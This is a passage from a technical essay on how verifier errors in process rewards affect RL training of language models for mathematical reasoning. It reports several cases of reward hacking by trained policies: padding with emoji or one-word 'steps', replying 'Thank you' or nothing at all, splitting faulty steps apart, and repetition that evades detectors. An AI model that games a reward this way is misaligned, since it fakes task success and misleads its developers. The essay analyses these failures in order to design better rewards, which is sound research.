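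$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)\big]=(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\alpha V^{\mu}(s).$$

The prover now appears only in the baseline. If it were a true shaping term, it would not affect the average direction of the update, and training with it would differ from outcome training only in the amount of noise.

In the earlier example, the weak base policy's chances of success after the elimination step and after the false claim differ by only 0.03. With α = 0.5, the PAV rule widens this gap to 0.33, while the summed rule widens it to only 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045.

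| | Gap between the steps with exact scores | Gap if the verifier overrates the false claim by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PAV rule (own advantage) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Advantages summed to the end | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The verifier's score, $f_k=Q^{\mu}+\varepsilon$, is the sum of the prover's value $Q^{\mu}$ and the verifier's error ε, so a rule that cancels one also cancels the other. Setlur and colleagues' rule keeps both. As a result, a prover can help train a policy that almost never succeeds, but ε also enters the average update. Its effect there depends on its size and on which steps' scores it raises.

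The difference is easy to miss in practice. If a developer passes PAV scores to a training program as ordinary step rewards, the program will probably sum them to the end of the response, which would remove most of the prover's intended contribution.

The appendix's conclusion about optimal policies may still be right when the values are exact, though for a different reason. If a step leaves no correct completion, its Q-value is 0 under every policy, including the prover. Exact advantages therefore never rank such a step above one that could lead to a correct answer, and a policy that is free to choose any step at any prefix can still learn to solve the problem every time.

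A learned verifier doesn't provide this protection. Setlur and colleagues set α to 5 for the 2-billion-parameter policy and 3 for the 9-billion-parameter policy in their reinforcement learning runs. With α = 5, a step after which the policy never succeeds gets more weight than one after which it always succeeds if the verifier scores the first step more than 0.2 higher.

### Raw values as rewards

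Setlur and colleagues also tried the prover's raw values, training on $Q^{\pi}+\alpha Q^{\mu}$ instead of $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$. In several runs, the policy learned to begin its answer to every question with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Their main text describes policies that only rephrase the problem without solving it. The four samples in the appendix each continue to a short solution and an answer, but three of the answers are wrong. For example, the policy wrote the right formula for the number of four-person committees a club of 25 can form, but gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

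A strong prover succeeds about as often after a restatement as before it. If that rate is 95%, using the raw value as the reward gives the restatement 0.95, though it achieves nothing, while using the advantage gives it 0. This difference seems to explain the problem, but the explanation is incomplete if each step gets only its own score, because raw values and advantages then differ only by a baseline and give the same average update.

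Setlur and colleagues attribute the practical difference to variance. This is plausible because exact Q-values gave a much noisier gradient than exact advantages in the example with three opening steps. When almost every weight is positive, each update raises the probability of whatever the policy has just written, so a common but useless opening can take over before the policy has tried many alternatives. If the training program sums the raw values over later steps, the incentive also changes, because each extra restatement adds another 0.95.

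In a related experiment, they trained a verifier on the initial base policy's Q-values, as earlier work had done, and used its raw scores as step rewards alongside the outcome reward. Test accuracy soon fell while the training reward kept rising. Unlike PAVs, this setup used raw values instead of advantages and the base policy instead of a separate prover, so either change could have caused the collapse. But they report a similar collapse with a separate prover's raw values, which suggests that using raw values was the cause.

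Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, examined more closely how a policy exploits summed raw scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. When they added raw process scores to the outcome reward, solutions became much longer, with many more steps. In one example, about a number sequence, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The solution then continued with "steps" that were just a single word or an emoji. Several of these received low but positive scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, and the rewards for the whole text added up to 146.42.

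The five sensible steps add up to only 4.78. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 and each process score counted once, so at 0.12 per step, 42 meaningless steps would earn as much reward as solving the problem. The verifier correctly gave the meaningless steps low scores, but summing those scores produced a large reward.

### Clip and delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, *clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

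$$r_k=\min(f_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With η = 0.7, the first three scores in the four-step solution, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, become rewards of 0, −0.1 and 0. Extra steps can no longer add reward, and steps that score below the threshold receive a negative reward. Verifier errors above the threshold no longer affect the reward. But if the verifier scores a sound step below the threshold, the penalty counts against that step and all the steps before it.

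Their other repair, *delta*, makes each step's reward its own score minus the *next* step's score. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. This looks like the PAV difference, but it runs the other way. In the four-step solution the rewards are 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, then 0.9 and 0. Summed to the end, they give weights of 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0, so each step before the last is left with its own score:

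$$R+\alpha f_k.$$

The sum telescopes here too, but it leaves the score *after* the step, which is not a baseline. An error of 0.2 in the score after step 2 therefore stays in the update for step 2. Since subtracting $f_{k-1}$ would not change the average gradient, the delta rule gives every step except the last the same average update as $R+\alpha(f_k-f_{k-1})$, which is the PAV rule with a different verifier. The two papers, both first circulated in October 2024, arrived at nearly the same reward, though Setlur and colleagues wanted to measure progress and Gao and colleagues wanted to stop the total reward from growing with length.

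Gao and colleagues compared the rewards on the MATH test set.

| Training reward | Accuracy with greedy answers (%) | Accuracy with sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome + raw scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome + normalised scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome + normalised scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
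| Outcome + clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome + delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome + clip and delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Preventing the collapse raised accuracy by about 20 points. Beyond that, the verifier raised greedy accuracy by less than one point and sampled accuracy by a little over one point. On six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combined rule beat the outcome reward on every measure except the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

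They also tested two simpler remedies, a constant penalty per step and dividing by length, on solutions they had padded with repeated or meaningless text. Both remedies could still give the padded versions a higher total than the original.

### The minimum

*PURE*, the method in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with the minimum. Developers who use a verifier to choose among finished solutions often rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and PURE does the same in training. Its verifier learned from Lightman and colleagues' human labels, so it scores whether each step is correct rather than how likely the solution is to succeed.

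In practice PURE uses a softened minimum. It multiplies each score by a share that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_k^{*}=\frac{e^{-f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/T}}\,f_k,$$

and then sums these rewards in the usual way. With the temperature $T$ = 0.1, as in the main experiments, the four-step solution gets weights of 0.64, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.01, compared with 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0 under the exact minimum. A developer has to change only the rewards and can leave the rest of the training program as it is.

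The paper illustrates the difference with a wrong nine-step solution whose first three steps only describe a plan. Summing the scores gives those steps weights of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gives the six calculation steps negative weights, so the policy learns to plan without calculating. The softened minimum with $T$ = 1 gives all nine steps negative weights, between −0.05 and −0.32.

When verifier scores were summed, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates, even when a tenth of the problems also had outcome rewards. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The experiment summed raw scores, so it is not evidence against summing the differences between scores.

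The minimum gave much better results. The table shows average scores for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Minimum only | Minimum, with outcome rewards on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many updates as outcome training to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The mixture had the highest average score, 53.3, which was 5 points above outcome training. However, 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems, where the mixture scored 82.5 and outcome training scored 60.0. The mixture also scored highest with the other two models, beating outcome training by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

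The minimum limits how much a solution can earn but does not make the policy attempt the problem. With process rewards alone, every run eventually led to reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at update 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. A polite phrase contains no mistake, so its lowest score can be higher than that of a real attempt with one doubtful line. The paper attributes the high scores to the verifier reading text from left to right, which means it cannot detect whether a step is the last one when scoring it. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

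The baseline caused another failure. An alternative version of PURE subtracted the average per-step reward of the other solutions to the same problem from the reward at every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 in total and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the verifier with no separate steps to compare.

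The third collapse happened despite outcome rewards. With process rewards doubled, Qwen2.5-7B trained normally until update 361, when some long, highly repetitive solutions began to count as correct because their final answers matched the key. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried setting the outcome reward of such solutions to 0, but the policy produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed. Neither the answer key nor the verifier penalised repetition, which was absent from the verifier's training data.

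### Using only the first error

Liu and colleagues (January 2026) use the verifier only to find the first error in a wrong solution, which discards most of the information in its scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step, and they treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. They chose this threshold because it worked best on ProcessBench.

Suppose the steps of a wrong solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90. The fourth step is the first error, so the first three steps get a weight of 0.5 and the last three get 0. Every step of a correct solution gets a weight of 1. The method then subtracts the average for all solutions sampled for the same problem.

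Under this rule, an error in a score matters only if it changes which step is the first to fall below the threshold. If the third step scored 0.82 instead of 0.92, the rewards would stay the same. If it scored 0.72, it would count as the first error and lose its reward of 0.5. The rule also suits a verifier that judges each step separately. If each step's reward were its score minus the previous step's score, the fifth step would earn 0.85 − 0.30 = +0.55 just for coming after a mistake.

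A false alarm can still mislead the policy. For example, the verifier might always flag a valid but unusual opening as an error, even though it leads to the right answer 40% of the time. That opening's average weight would be 0.4. A conventional opening that the verifier accepts but that never leads to the right answer would get 0.5, so training would favour it.

Part of the evidence for rewarding good prefixes comes from an analysis of 3,000 wrong solutions. In 88% of them, at least one step came before the first error, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues then generated 32 continuations from each good prefix on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students. This produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 full attempts. But with up to 32 prefixes per problem, the continuations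 can amount to 1,024 attempts, so some of these successes may be due to the larger number of tries.

The training results are better evidence. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. The outcome-only method is GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem. The mixed method adds each solution's average raw verifier score to its outcome reward.

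| Model | Outcome only | Mixed with average raw score | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Averaging removes the direct reward for extra steps, but the mixed method still did worse than outcome training on all three models. That method gives every step the same weight, so a mistake gets as much credit as the steps before it. Using only the first error improved scores by 1.4 to 1.9 points over outcome training and made each update take about 1.1 times as long.

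For Qwen3-4B, which was already trained to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues also had to raise negative weights on sound steps to 0, so that training wouldn't discourage those steps on problems the model usually solves. For example, if seven of eight solutions are correct and the eighth goes wrong halfway through, the group's average is about 0.91, so the good half of the failed solution would otherwise get a weight of 0.5 − 0.91 = −0.41.

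They also prove that, on a simple tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with depth for outcome rewards but roughly linearly for theirs. Like the PAV theorem, the stated result has no term for the verifier's mistakes.

The first version of the reward could be hacked in a different way. The method recognises steps by the literal words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the policy learned to split a large faulty step into many small ones. The harmless opening pieces then counted as part of the good prefix and earned a reward. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the last part of each good prefix, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, but they acknowledge that the best length may differ in other settings and that the method still depends on the step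 format.

Changing how the text is divided doesn't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that divided solutions at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags. Some gave outcome rewards only for the answer and process rewards for the reasoning, while others used a weighted mixture of the two. The process rewards came from a language model judge, checks on intermediate values, or measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal on any of the three model sizes or either of the two datasets. The experiments didn't use a verifier trained on completions, so they don't test PAVs. The paper also reports that a plausible step reward for linear algebra looked very different from one for logical inference.

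## How a verifier error changes one policy update

When the values are exact, a prover adds to the gain from one small update only through the covariance between its advantages and the base policy's. A PAV supplies $A^{\mu}+\varepsilon$ instead of $A^{\mu}$, which adds one term to the formula:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \mathrm{Var}(A^{\pi})+\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})+\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,A^{\pi})\Big]$$

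Here ε is the error in a step's estimated advantage, and the variance and covariances are again over the base policy's possible steps at each prefix. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it omits terms in η² and higher powers of the learning rate η.

### Which errors matter

If the verifier makes the same error on every step at a prefix, the error cancels, as it does with the offset verifier. Only differences between the errors on competing steps affect the gain.

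A verifier error that varies between steps does not change the first-order gain from an update if the error is uncorrelated with the base policy's advantage. Suppose three equally likely steps have advantages of +0.05, 0 and −0.05 under the base policy, and the verifier's errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The error shifts probability from the middle step to the better and worse steps in equal amounts, so the effects on the gain cancel.

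An error that favours worse steps has a negative covariance with $A^{\pi}$ and causes a loss proportional to α. An error that favours better steps has a positive covariance and makes the gain larger than it would be with exact advantages.

The base policy's gain depends only on the sum $A^{\mu}+\varepsilon$. A perfectly accurate verifier for a poorly matched prover can therefore reduce that gain as much as an inaccurate verifier for a well-matched prover. More labels or a larger verifier would help only when the verifier is inaccurate.

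### Two steps and a Best-of-4 prover

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to choose either of two steps at some prefix, and succeeds 30% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. The base policy's advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, with a variance of 0.0025. A Best-of-4 prover succeeds 76% and 59% of the time after the same steps. These values are about 0.085 above and below their average, so their covariance with the base policy's advantages is 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.0042.

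Now suppose the verifier scores the better step 0.10 too low and the worse one 0.10 too high. These errors have a covariance of −0.005 with the base policy's advantages. The table gives this prefix's contribution to the gain per unit of learning rate. Outcome rewards alone would contribute 0.0025.

| Verifier | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.0067 | +0.0237 |
| Better step 0.10 too low, worse step 0.10 too high | +0.0017 | −0.0013 |
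| Better step 0.10 too high, worse step 0.10 too low | +0.0117 | +0.0487 |

With α = 1, the misleading verifier slows learning, but the outcome signal is still strong enough to move the policy towards the better step. The contribution turns negative once α exceeds about 3.3. With α = 5, the weight that Setlur and colleagues used for Gemma 2B, the update makes the worse step more likely. A smaller learning rate would reduce the damage from each update but would not change its direction. (Their reinforcement learning runs used ordinary fine-tuned models as provers, not Best-of-4, so these figures do not describe their runs.)

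Small errors in the base policy's estimated values are enough to produce this result. For example, a verifier might predict $Q^{\pi}$ values of about 0.24 and 0.25 for the two steps when the true values are 0.30 and 0.20. Converting these predictions to Best-of-4 values gives errors of −0.10 and +0.10.

### How much error a prefix can tolerate

The example can be turned into a general limit. Let sd be the standard deviation over the base policy's possible steps at a prefix, and corr the correlation. For a given sd(ε), the most harmful error is one with a correlation of −1 with $A^{\pi}$. The prefix's contribution per unit of learning rate is then

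$$\mathrm{sd}(A^{\pi})^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{corr}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})\,\mathrm{sd}(A^{\mu})\,\mathrm{sd}(A^{\pi})-\alpha\,\mathrm{sd}(\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{sd}(A^{\pi}).$$

Dividing by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sd}(A^{\pi})$ shows that the contribution stays positive as long as

$$\mathrm{sd}(\varepsilon)<\frac{\mathrm{sd}(A^{\pi})}{\alpha}+\mathrm{corr}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})\,\mathrm{sd}(A^{\mu}).$$

The right side is the limit on the verifier's error. In the example, sd($A^{\pi}$) is 0.05, sd($A^{\mu}$) is 0.085 and the correlation is 1, so the limit is 0.05 + 0.085 = 0.135 for α = 1 and 0.01 + 0.085 = 0.095 for α = 5. The verifier's error is 0.10, so the update helps when α = 1 and does harm when α = 5.

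The first term of the budget comes from the outcome signal and shrinks as α grows, while the second comes from the prover and doesn't depend on α. If the prover's advantages are uncorrelated with the base policy's, only the first term remains, and at α = 5 a verifier error of 0.01 could cancel the whole gain.

The process reward improves on outcome rewards alone only if the verifier meets a stricter condition, that $A^{\mu}+\varepsilon$ has a positive covariance with $A^{\pi}$. In the worst case, this requires sd(ε) to be below the second term alone, here 0.085. With an error of 0.10 in the harmful direction, adding the process reward is therefore worse than leaving it out for every positive α, even where the policy still improves.

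Most errors are less harmful than the worst case. If the error's correlation with $A^{\pi}$ is −0.5 instead of −1, the budget doubles, to 0.27 and 0.19. An error that exceeds the budget at one prefix also doesn't necessarily make the whole update harmful, because the gain is an average over prefixes. Suppose all prefixes look like the example, α is 5, and the verifier's error makes the policy worse at a fifth of them, while the verifier is exact at the rest. The average contribution is then 0.8 × 0.0237 − 0.2 × 0.0013, or about +0.019, so the policy improves overall despite getting worse at the misjudged prefixes.

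In practice, developers can't calculate the budget without knowing the advantages. Setlur and colleagues chose α by results on held-out problems. They started at 10, halved it until a run clearly improved on outcome rewards at 5, and then searched from 0.5 to 6 in steps of 0.5. If the advantages were exact and positively correlated with the base policy's, the first-order gain would keep rising with α, so the poor result at 10 shows that something this account leaves out limits α. Verifier error could be the cause, but the budget in the example falls only from 0.095 to 0.090 between α = 5 and α = 10. Sampling noise or the size of the updates could also explain the result, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

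### Fresh noise and recurring error

Advantages estimated from the prover's rollouts would also be inaccurate. With 20 rollouts after each step in the example, the standard errors are 0.096 and 0.110, about the size of the verifier's errors. But estimates from fresh rollouts are independent of earlier ones and correct on average, so their errors don't change the expected update.

A single pair of estimates puts the two steps in the wrong order about 12% of the time. Averaging ten such pairs reduces this to about 1 in 10,000. A verifier with independent errors of 0.10 on each prefix would also misorder about 12% of pairs like this one, but it would misorder the same pairs on every visit. The verifier that is wrong by −0.10 and +0.10 always estimates the gap as −0.03 instead of +0.17.

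Language models rarely write the same prefix twice, so the averaging mostly happens across similar steps, through the parameters they share. Rollout noise on one elimination step is unrelated to the noise on the next, so the two partly cancel. If a verifier scores an elimination step too low because of its wording, it probably scores the next one too low as well, and the errors add up in the same parameters.

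Unlucky completions drawn while the policy is training affect one update. If they were instead used earlier to label the verifier's training data, and the verifier memorised that label, the error recurs whenever the policy writes a similar prefix.

Independent noise still makes updates less steady. At α = 5, a standard error of 0.10 adds noise of 0.5 to the step's weight, compared with 0.43 from the outcome reward when the policy succeeds a quarter of the time. The developer needs more samples or a lower learning rate to compensate.

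### When a learned estimate adds no bias

A learned estimate can be wrong about individual steps and still leave the expected gradient exactly right. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) proves that this happens under two conditions. Let $f_w$ be an estimate of $Q^{\pi}$ with parameters $w$, and let θ be the policy's parameters.

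The first condition is that least-squares training has converged on prefixes and steps drawn from the current policy, so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with every direction in which the estimate could still change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(Q^{\pi}-f_w)\,\nabla_w f_w\big]=0.$$

The second, called compatibility, is that these directions are the ones in which the policy itself can change:

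$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(Q^{\pi}-f_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\big]=0.$$

The left side is the error's whole contribution to the policy gradient, so using $f_w$ in place of $Q^{\pi}$ changes nothing on average.

For example, suppose three equally likely steps have true advantages of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the probability of the first step and lowers the probabilities of the other two equally. The compatible estimate must then give the second and third steps the same value.

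| Step | True advantage | Compatible estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The errors on the last two steps do no harm because this policy cannot change those steps' relative probabilities. An incompatible estimate with errors of −0.1 on the first step and +0.1 on the second would halve the gradient. Under the covariance formula, the errors in the table would be harmful, because the formula assumes that the policy can adjust every step separately. With shared parameters, the harm depends on how the error's gradient is aligned with the true gradient.

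For a softmax policy that is linear in some features of the steps, the natural compatible estimate is linear in the same features, adjusted to average zero at each prefix, so it estimates the advantage rather than $Q^{\pi}$. Sutton et al. report a colleague's observation that linearity in these features may be the only way to satisfy the compatibility condition. For a tabular policy, the features can match every advantage, so a converged fit has no error.

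A separately trained verifier meets neither condition. A PAV is a 9-billion-parameter network with its own nonlinear representation of the text, even when the policy is a different model with 2 billion parameters, so the directions in which the two can change don't match. Its training data come from the prover's solutions, with extra weight on rare values, rather than from prefixes the current policy visits. Setlur and colleagues also keep the PAV fixed during reinforcement learning, whereas the convergence proof by Sutton and colleagues requires refitting the estimate after every change to the policy.

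A PAV also deliberately estimates $A^{\mu}$ rather than $Q^{\pi}$. The corresponding requirement would be that the error ε contributes nothing to the gradient, but the PAV's training doesn't enforce this. Better training can shrink the error and limit the possible harm, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the remaining error to cancel.

### Errors that help over a whole run

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts reward errors by their effect on training over time instead of their size. Its theory covers a policy that chooses one complete answer to a single prompt and learns from exact gradients in very small updates. Training uses a proxy reward, while a separate true reward measures success. In the simplest case, the policy is a softmax with one adjustable number for each answer, which grows at a rate of

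$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's proxy reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average.

A wrong score below the policy's initial average is usually harmless. The average never falls during this idealised training, so the answer generally won't gain probability. The exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score. Errors on very improbable answers also usually do little harm, because an answer's growth rate includes its probability. A proposition in the paper bounds their effect, but the bound weakens quickly as training continues. If rewards range from −1 to 1, errors can be as large as 2, and feature vectors have length 1, the bound guarantees that the trained policy differs by at most 0.01 in total variation distance (half the sum of the changes in probability) only when the misjudged answers have an initial probability below about 1 in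 2 million for one unit of training time, or about 1 in 50 billion for two.

A verifier error can harm training by giving a bad answer a higher reward than the best one. It can also do harm by giving a middling reward to a bad answer that the policy already produces often. In the second case, the best answer still has the highest reward, but the policy may keep producing the bad one for a long time.

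The same mechanism explains the beneficial errors. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 93% and a bad one 6%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.694, so the best answer is 0.306 above average and the mediocre one 0.106. Each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times this difference, which is 0.01 × 0.306 = 0.003 for the best answer and 0.93 × 0.106 = 0.099 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit grows about 32 times as fast, so the best answer at first becomes less likely. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's logit falls and the best answer gains probability from the start.

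The main theorem compares training times in this situation. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best answer. Training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best possible reward, while training with the mediocre answer marked down takes at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

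The proven advantage is weaker in relative terms, because the ratio of the two bounds, ignoring constants, grows only as $p^{-1/13}$. The best answer must become ten trillion times less likely for that ratio to grow tenfold. The actual ratio could be larger, since the first bound is only a minimum. The conditions are also narrow. With the paper's simulation rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy must start with 92% to 96% of its probability on the mediocre answer and less than about one in a million on the best. In the simulations, though, the policy does settle on the mediocre answer and stall, and it goes directly to the best one when the mediocre answer's reward is −1.

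The result also depends on how similar the answers are. If raising the probability of the mediocre answer lowers that of the best one through shared parameters, the delay is provably even longer. If the two answers are very similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one, and scoring the mediocre one lower may then prevent that.

The first-order formula wrongly classifies this helpful error as harmful. In the example with probabilities of 1%, 93% and 6%, the first-order gain per unit of learning rate is 0.184 with the true reward but only 0.006 when the verifier marks down the mediocre answer. With an ordinary gradient instead of the natural one, the true reward drops at first, because a fairly good answer becomes less likely before the best one has become common.

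The error's effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, the log-odds between two answers change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, however rare the answers are. The best answer would overtake the mediocre one after about 23 units of training time with the true reward and 2.3 with the altered one. The error still speeds up learning, but learning doesn't stall under the true reward.

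### Tests on language models

The researchers used these categories to improve on ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. Their version doesn't count a misranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since such a misranking is probably harmless. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, and used another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it left most of the variation unexplained.

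A second experiment tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints in each response. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The paper also reports cases with one much easier constraint in which partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial probabilities of satisfying each constraint do not alone determine which reward works better.

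### From whole answers to steps

The paper leaves process rewards to future work. But choosing the next step at a single prefix resembles choosing a complete answer, so some of the reasoning carries over. In the equations example, if the verifier scores the false claim 0.3 instead of the prover's true value of 0.1, the score is still below the average for that prefix, so the claim still loses probability.

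With the base policy's original success rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 and α = 1, this error reduces the first-order gain at the prefix from 0.144 to 0.120. The policy still learns to avoid the false claim, but about a sixth more slowly.

The argument about improbable answers also holds for one update, because the covariance weights each step by its probability. It is less reliable over many updates, since a step that is rare now may become common after the policy changes elsewhere.

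The argument that some errors are beneficial is the hardest to transfer from finished answers to individual steps. A finished answer's true reward is fixed, but $Q^{\pi}$ after a step can rise as the policy learns to continue from it. A step that looks mediocre now may be the start of the best solution. If a verifier marks it down, the policy stops visiting the prefixes where it could have learned to finish that solution. Deliberately underrating mediocre steps is therefore risky unless the developer knows that a better solution starts with a different step.

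This difference also limits the comparison with partial credit. In the planted-sequence task, each correct token is part of the full solution, so rewarding it brings the policy closer to complete success. But satisfying an easy formatting constraint may not help the model satisfy the harder one. A process reward is useful when progress on early steps makes the later ones easier to learn, and the size of the verifier's error doesn't measure this.

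### How well first-order predictions work

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared first-order predictions with training results. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories of about 1,000 words and used another copy of the same model as the grader. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert, and its scores were treated as the true reward. They derived the expected gain as the learning rate times the average product of the two graders' advantages, the same kind of covariance as in the formula for steps.

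The predictions generally overestimated the rise in the expert's scores. When Ye and Benton added up the predicted changes over a run, most were positive even while the expert's scores were falling. Around update 560, the estimate based on gradients predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

Measurements of correlation support the same conclusion. Among verifiers made by similar methods, those that agreed more with the expert at the start usually gave better results. But the agreement declined during training, and in some later rounds the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was still positive. Measuring the correlation reliably took on the order of a thousand samples. A developer could therefore use it to compare verifiers, but a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that the next stretch of training will help.

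Ye and Benton suggest that the mistakes occur because quality rises gradually but can collapse suddenly through incoherence, invented details or excessive length. A first-order estimate measures the slope at the current policy, so it can miss a collapse that a small change in the policy would cause.

Large updates explain only part of the pattern. In the two-step example with exact advantages and α = 5, a learning rate of 1 gives a true gain of 0.022 where the formula predicts 0.024, and a learning rate of 3 gives 0.044 where it predicts 0.071. The formula overestimates these gains because probabilities can't exceed 1. But at a single prefix like this one, it would overestimate the size of a loss in the same way, so large updates would not make it predict a gain where there is a loss.

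The estimate may also be too optimistic because of how it is calculated. Ye and Benton get the expert's gradient by replacing the proxy's rewards with the expert's in the same calculation, which suggests that both gradients come from the same batch of 64 stories. If so, a story that both graders rate highly adds to the predicted gain simply because the update makes that exact story more likely, even though the policy will almost never write it again. Using separate batches for the two gradients would remove this bias.

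The study covers whole texts from two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and the published comparison of predicted and actual gains uses only the story task. Gains would be harder to predict for individual steps, because changing an early step also changes which later prefixes the policy reaches and which verifier errors affect it there.

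## How errors build up over long solutions and many updates

An error that has little effect in one update can do serious damage if it recurs at every step of a solution or over hundreds of updates. Within a solution, each misjudged step can lead to a worse prefix. During training, each update changes which prefixes the policy writes, and the verifier may be less accurate on the new ones.

### The worst case over a whole solution

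Suppose a policy always takes the step with the highest estimate of $Q^{\mu}$, and that every verifier error lies between −ε and +ε. Let $f(s,a)$ be the verifier's estimate and $g$ the step with the highest estimate at prefix $s$. For any other step $a$,

$$Q^{\mu}(s,g)\;\ge\; f(s,g)-\varepsilon\;\ge\; f(s,a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\; Q^{\mu}(s,a)-2\varepsilon.$$

The chosen step is therefore at most 2ε worse than any alternative, including the average step of the prover, so its advantage $A^{\mu}(s,g)$ is at least −2ε. By the performance difference lemma, the policy's chance of success minus the prover's is the sum of these advantages along the policy's own solutions. Over $H$ steps, the policy can fall short of the prover by at most

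$$2H\varepsilon.$$

For ten steps and an error of at most 0.05, the bound on the shortfall is 1, which guarantees nothing because a chance of success can't fall by more than 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the error would have to stay below 0.005 at every prefix. Estimating a value near 0.3 from rollouts with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 8,400 completions.

The worst case can nearly be reached. Suppose the prover solves a ten-step problem 89% of the time. At each of the first nine steps, it has a sound choice, which it always takes, and a bad one that would lower its chance of success by 0.099. If the verifier scores the sound choice 0.05 too low and the bad one 0.05 too high, the bad one scores 0.001 higher. Following the verifier's scores through all nine steps therefore reduces the chance of success to 0. Only the last step is safe, because a finished solution has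 a true value of 0 or 1, and an error of 0.05 cannot make a wrong solution score higher than a correct one.

### Errors on the prefixes the policy visits

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the largest possible error, in the worst direction, at every step. Keeping track of the individual errors $\varepsilon(s,a)$ gives a sharper result:

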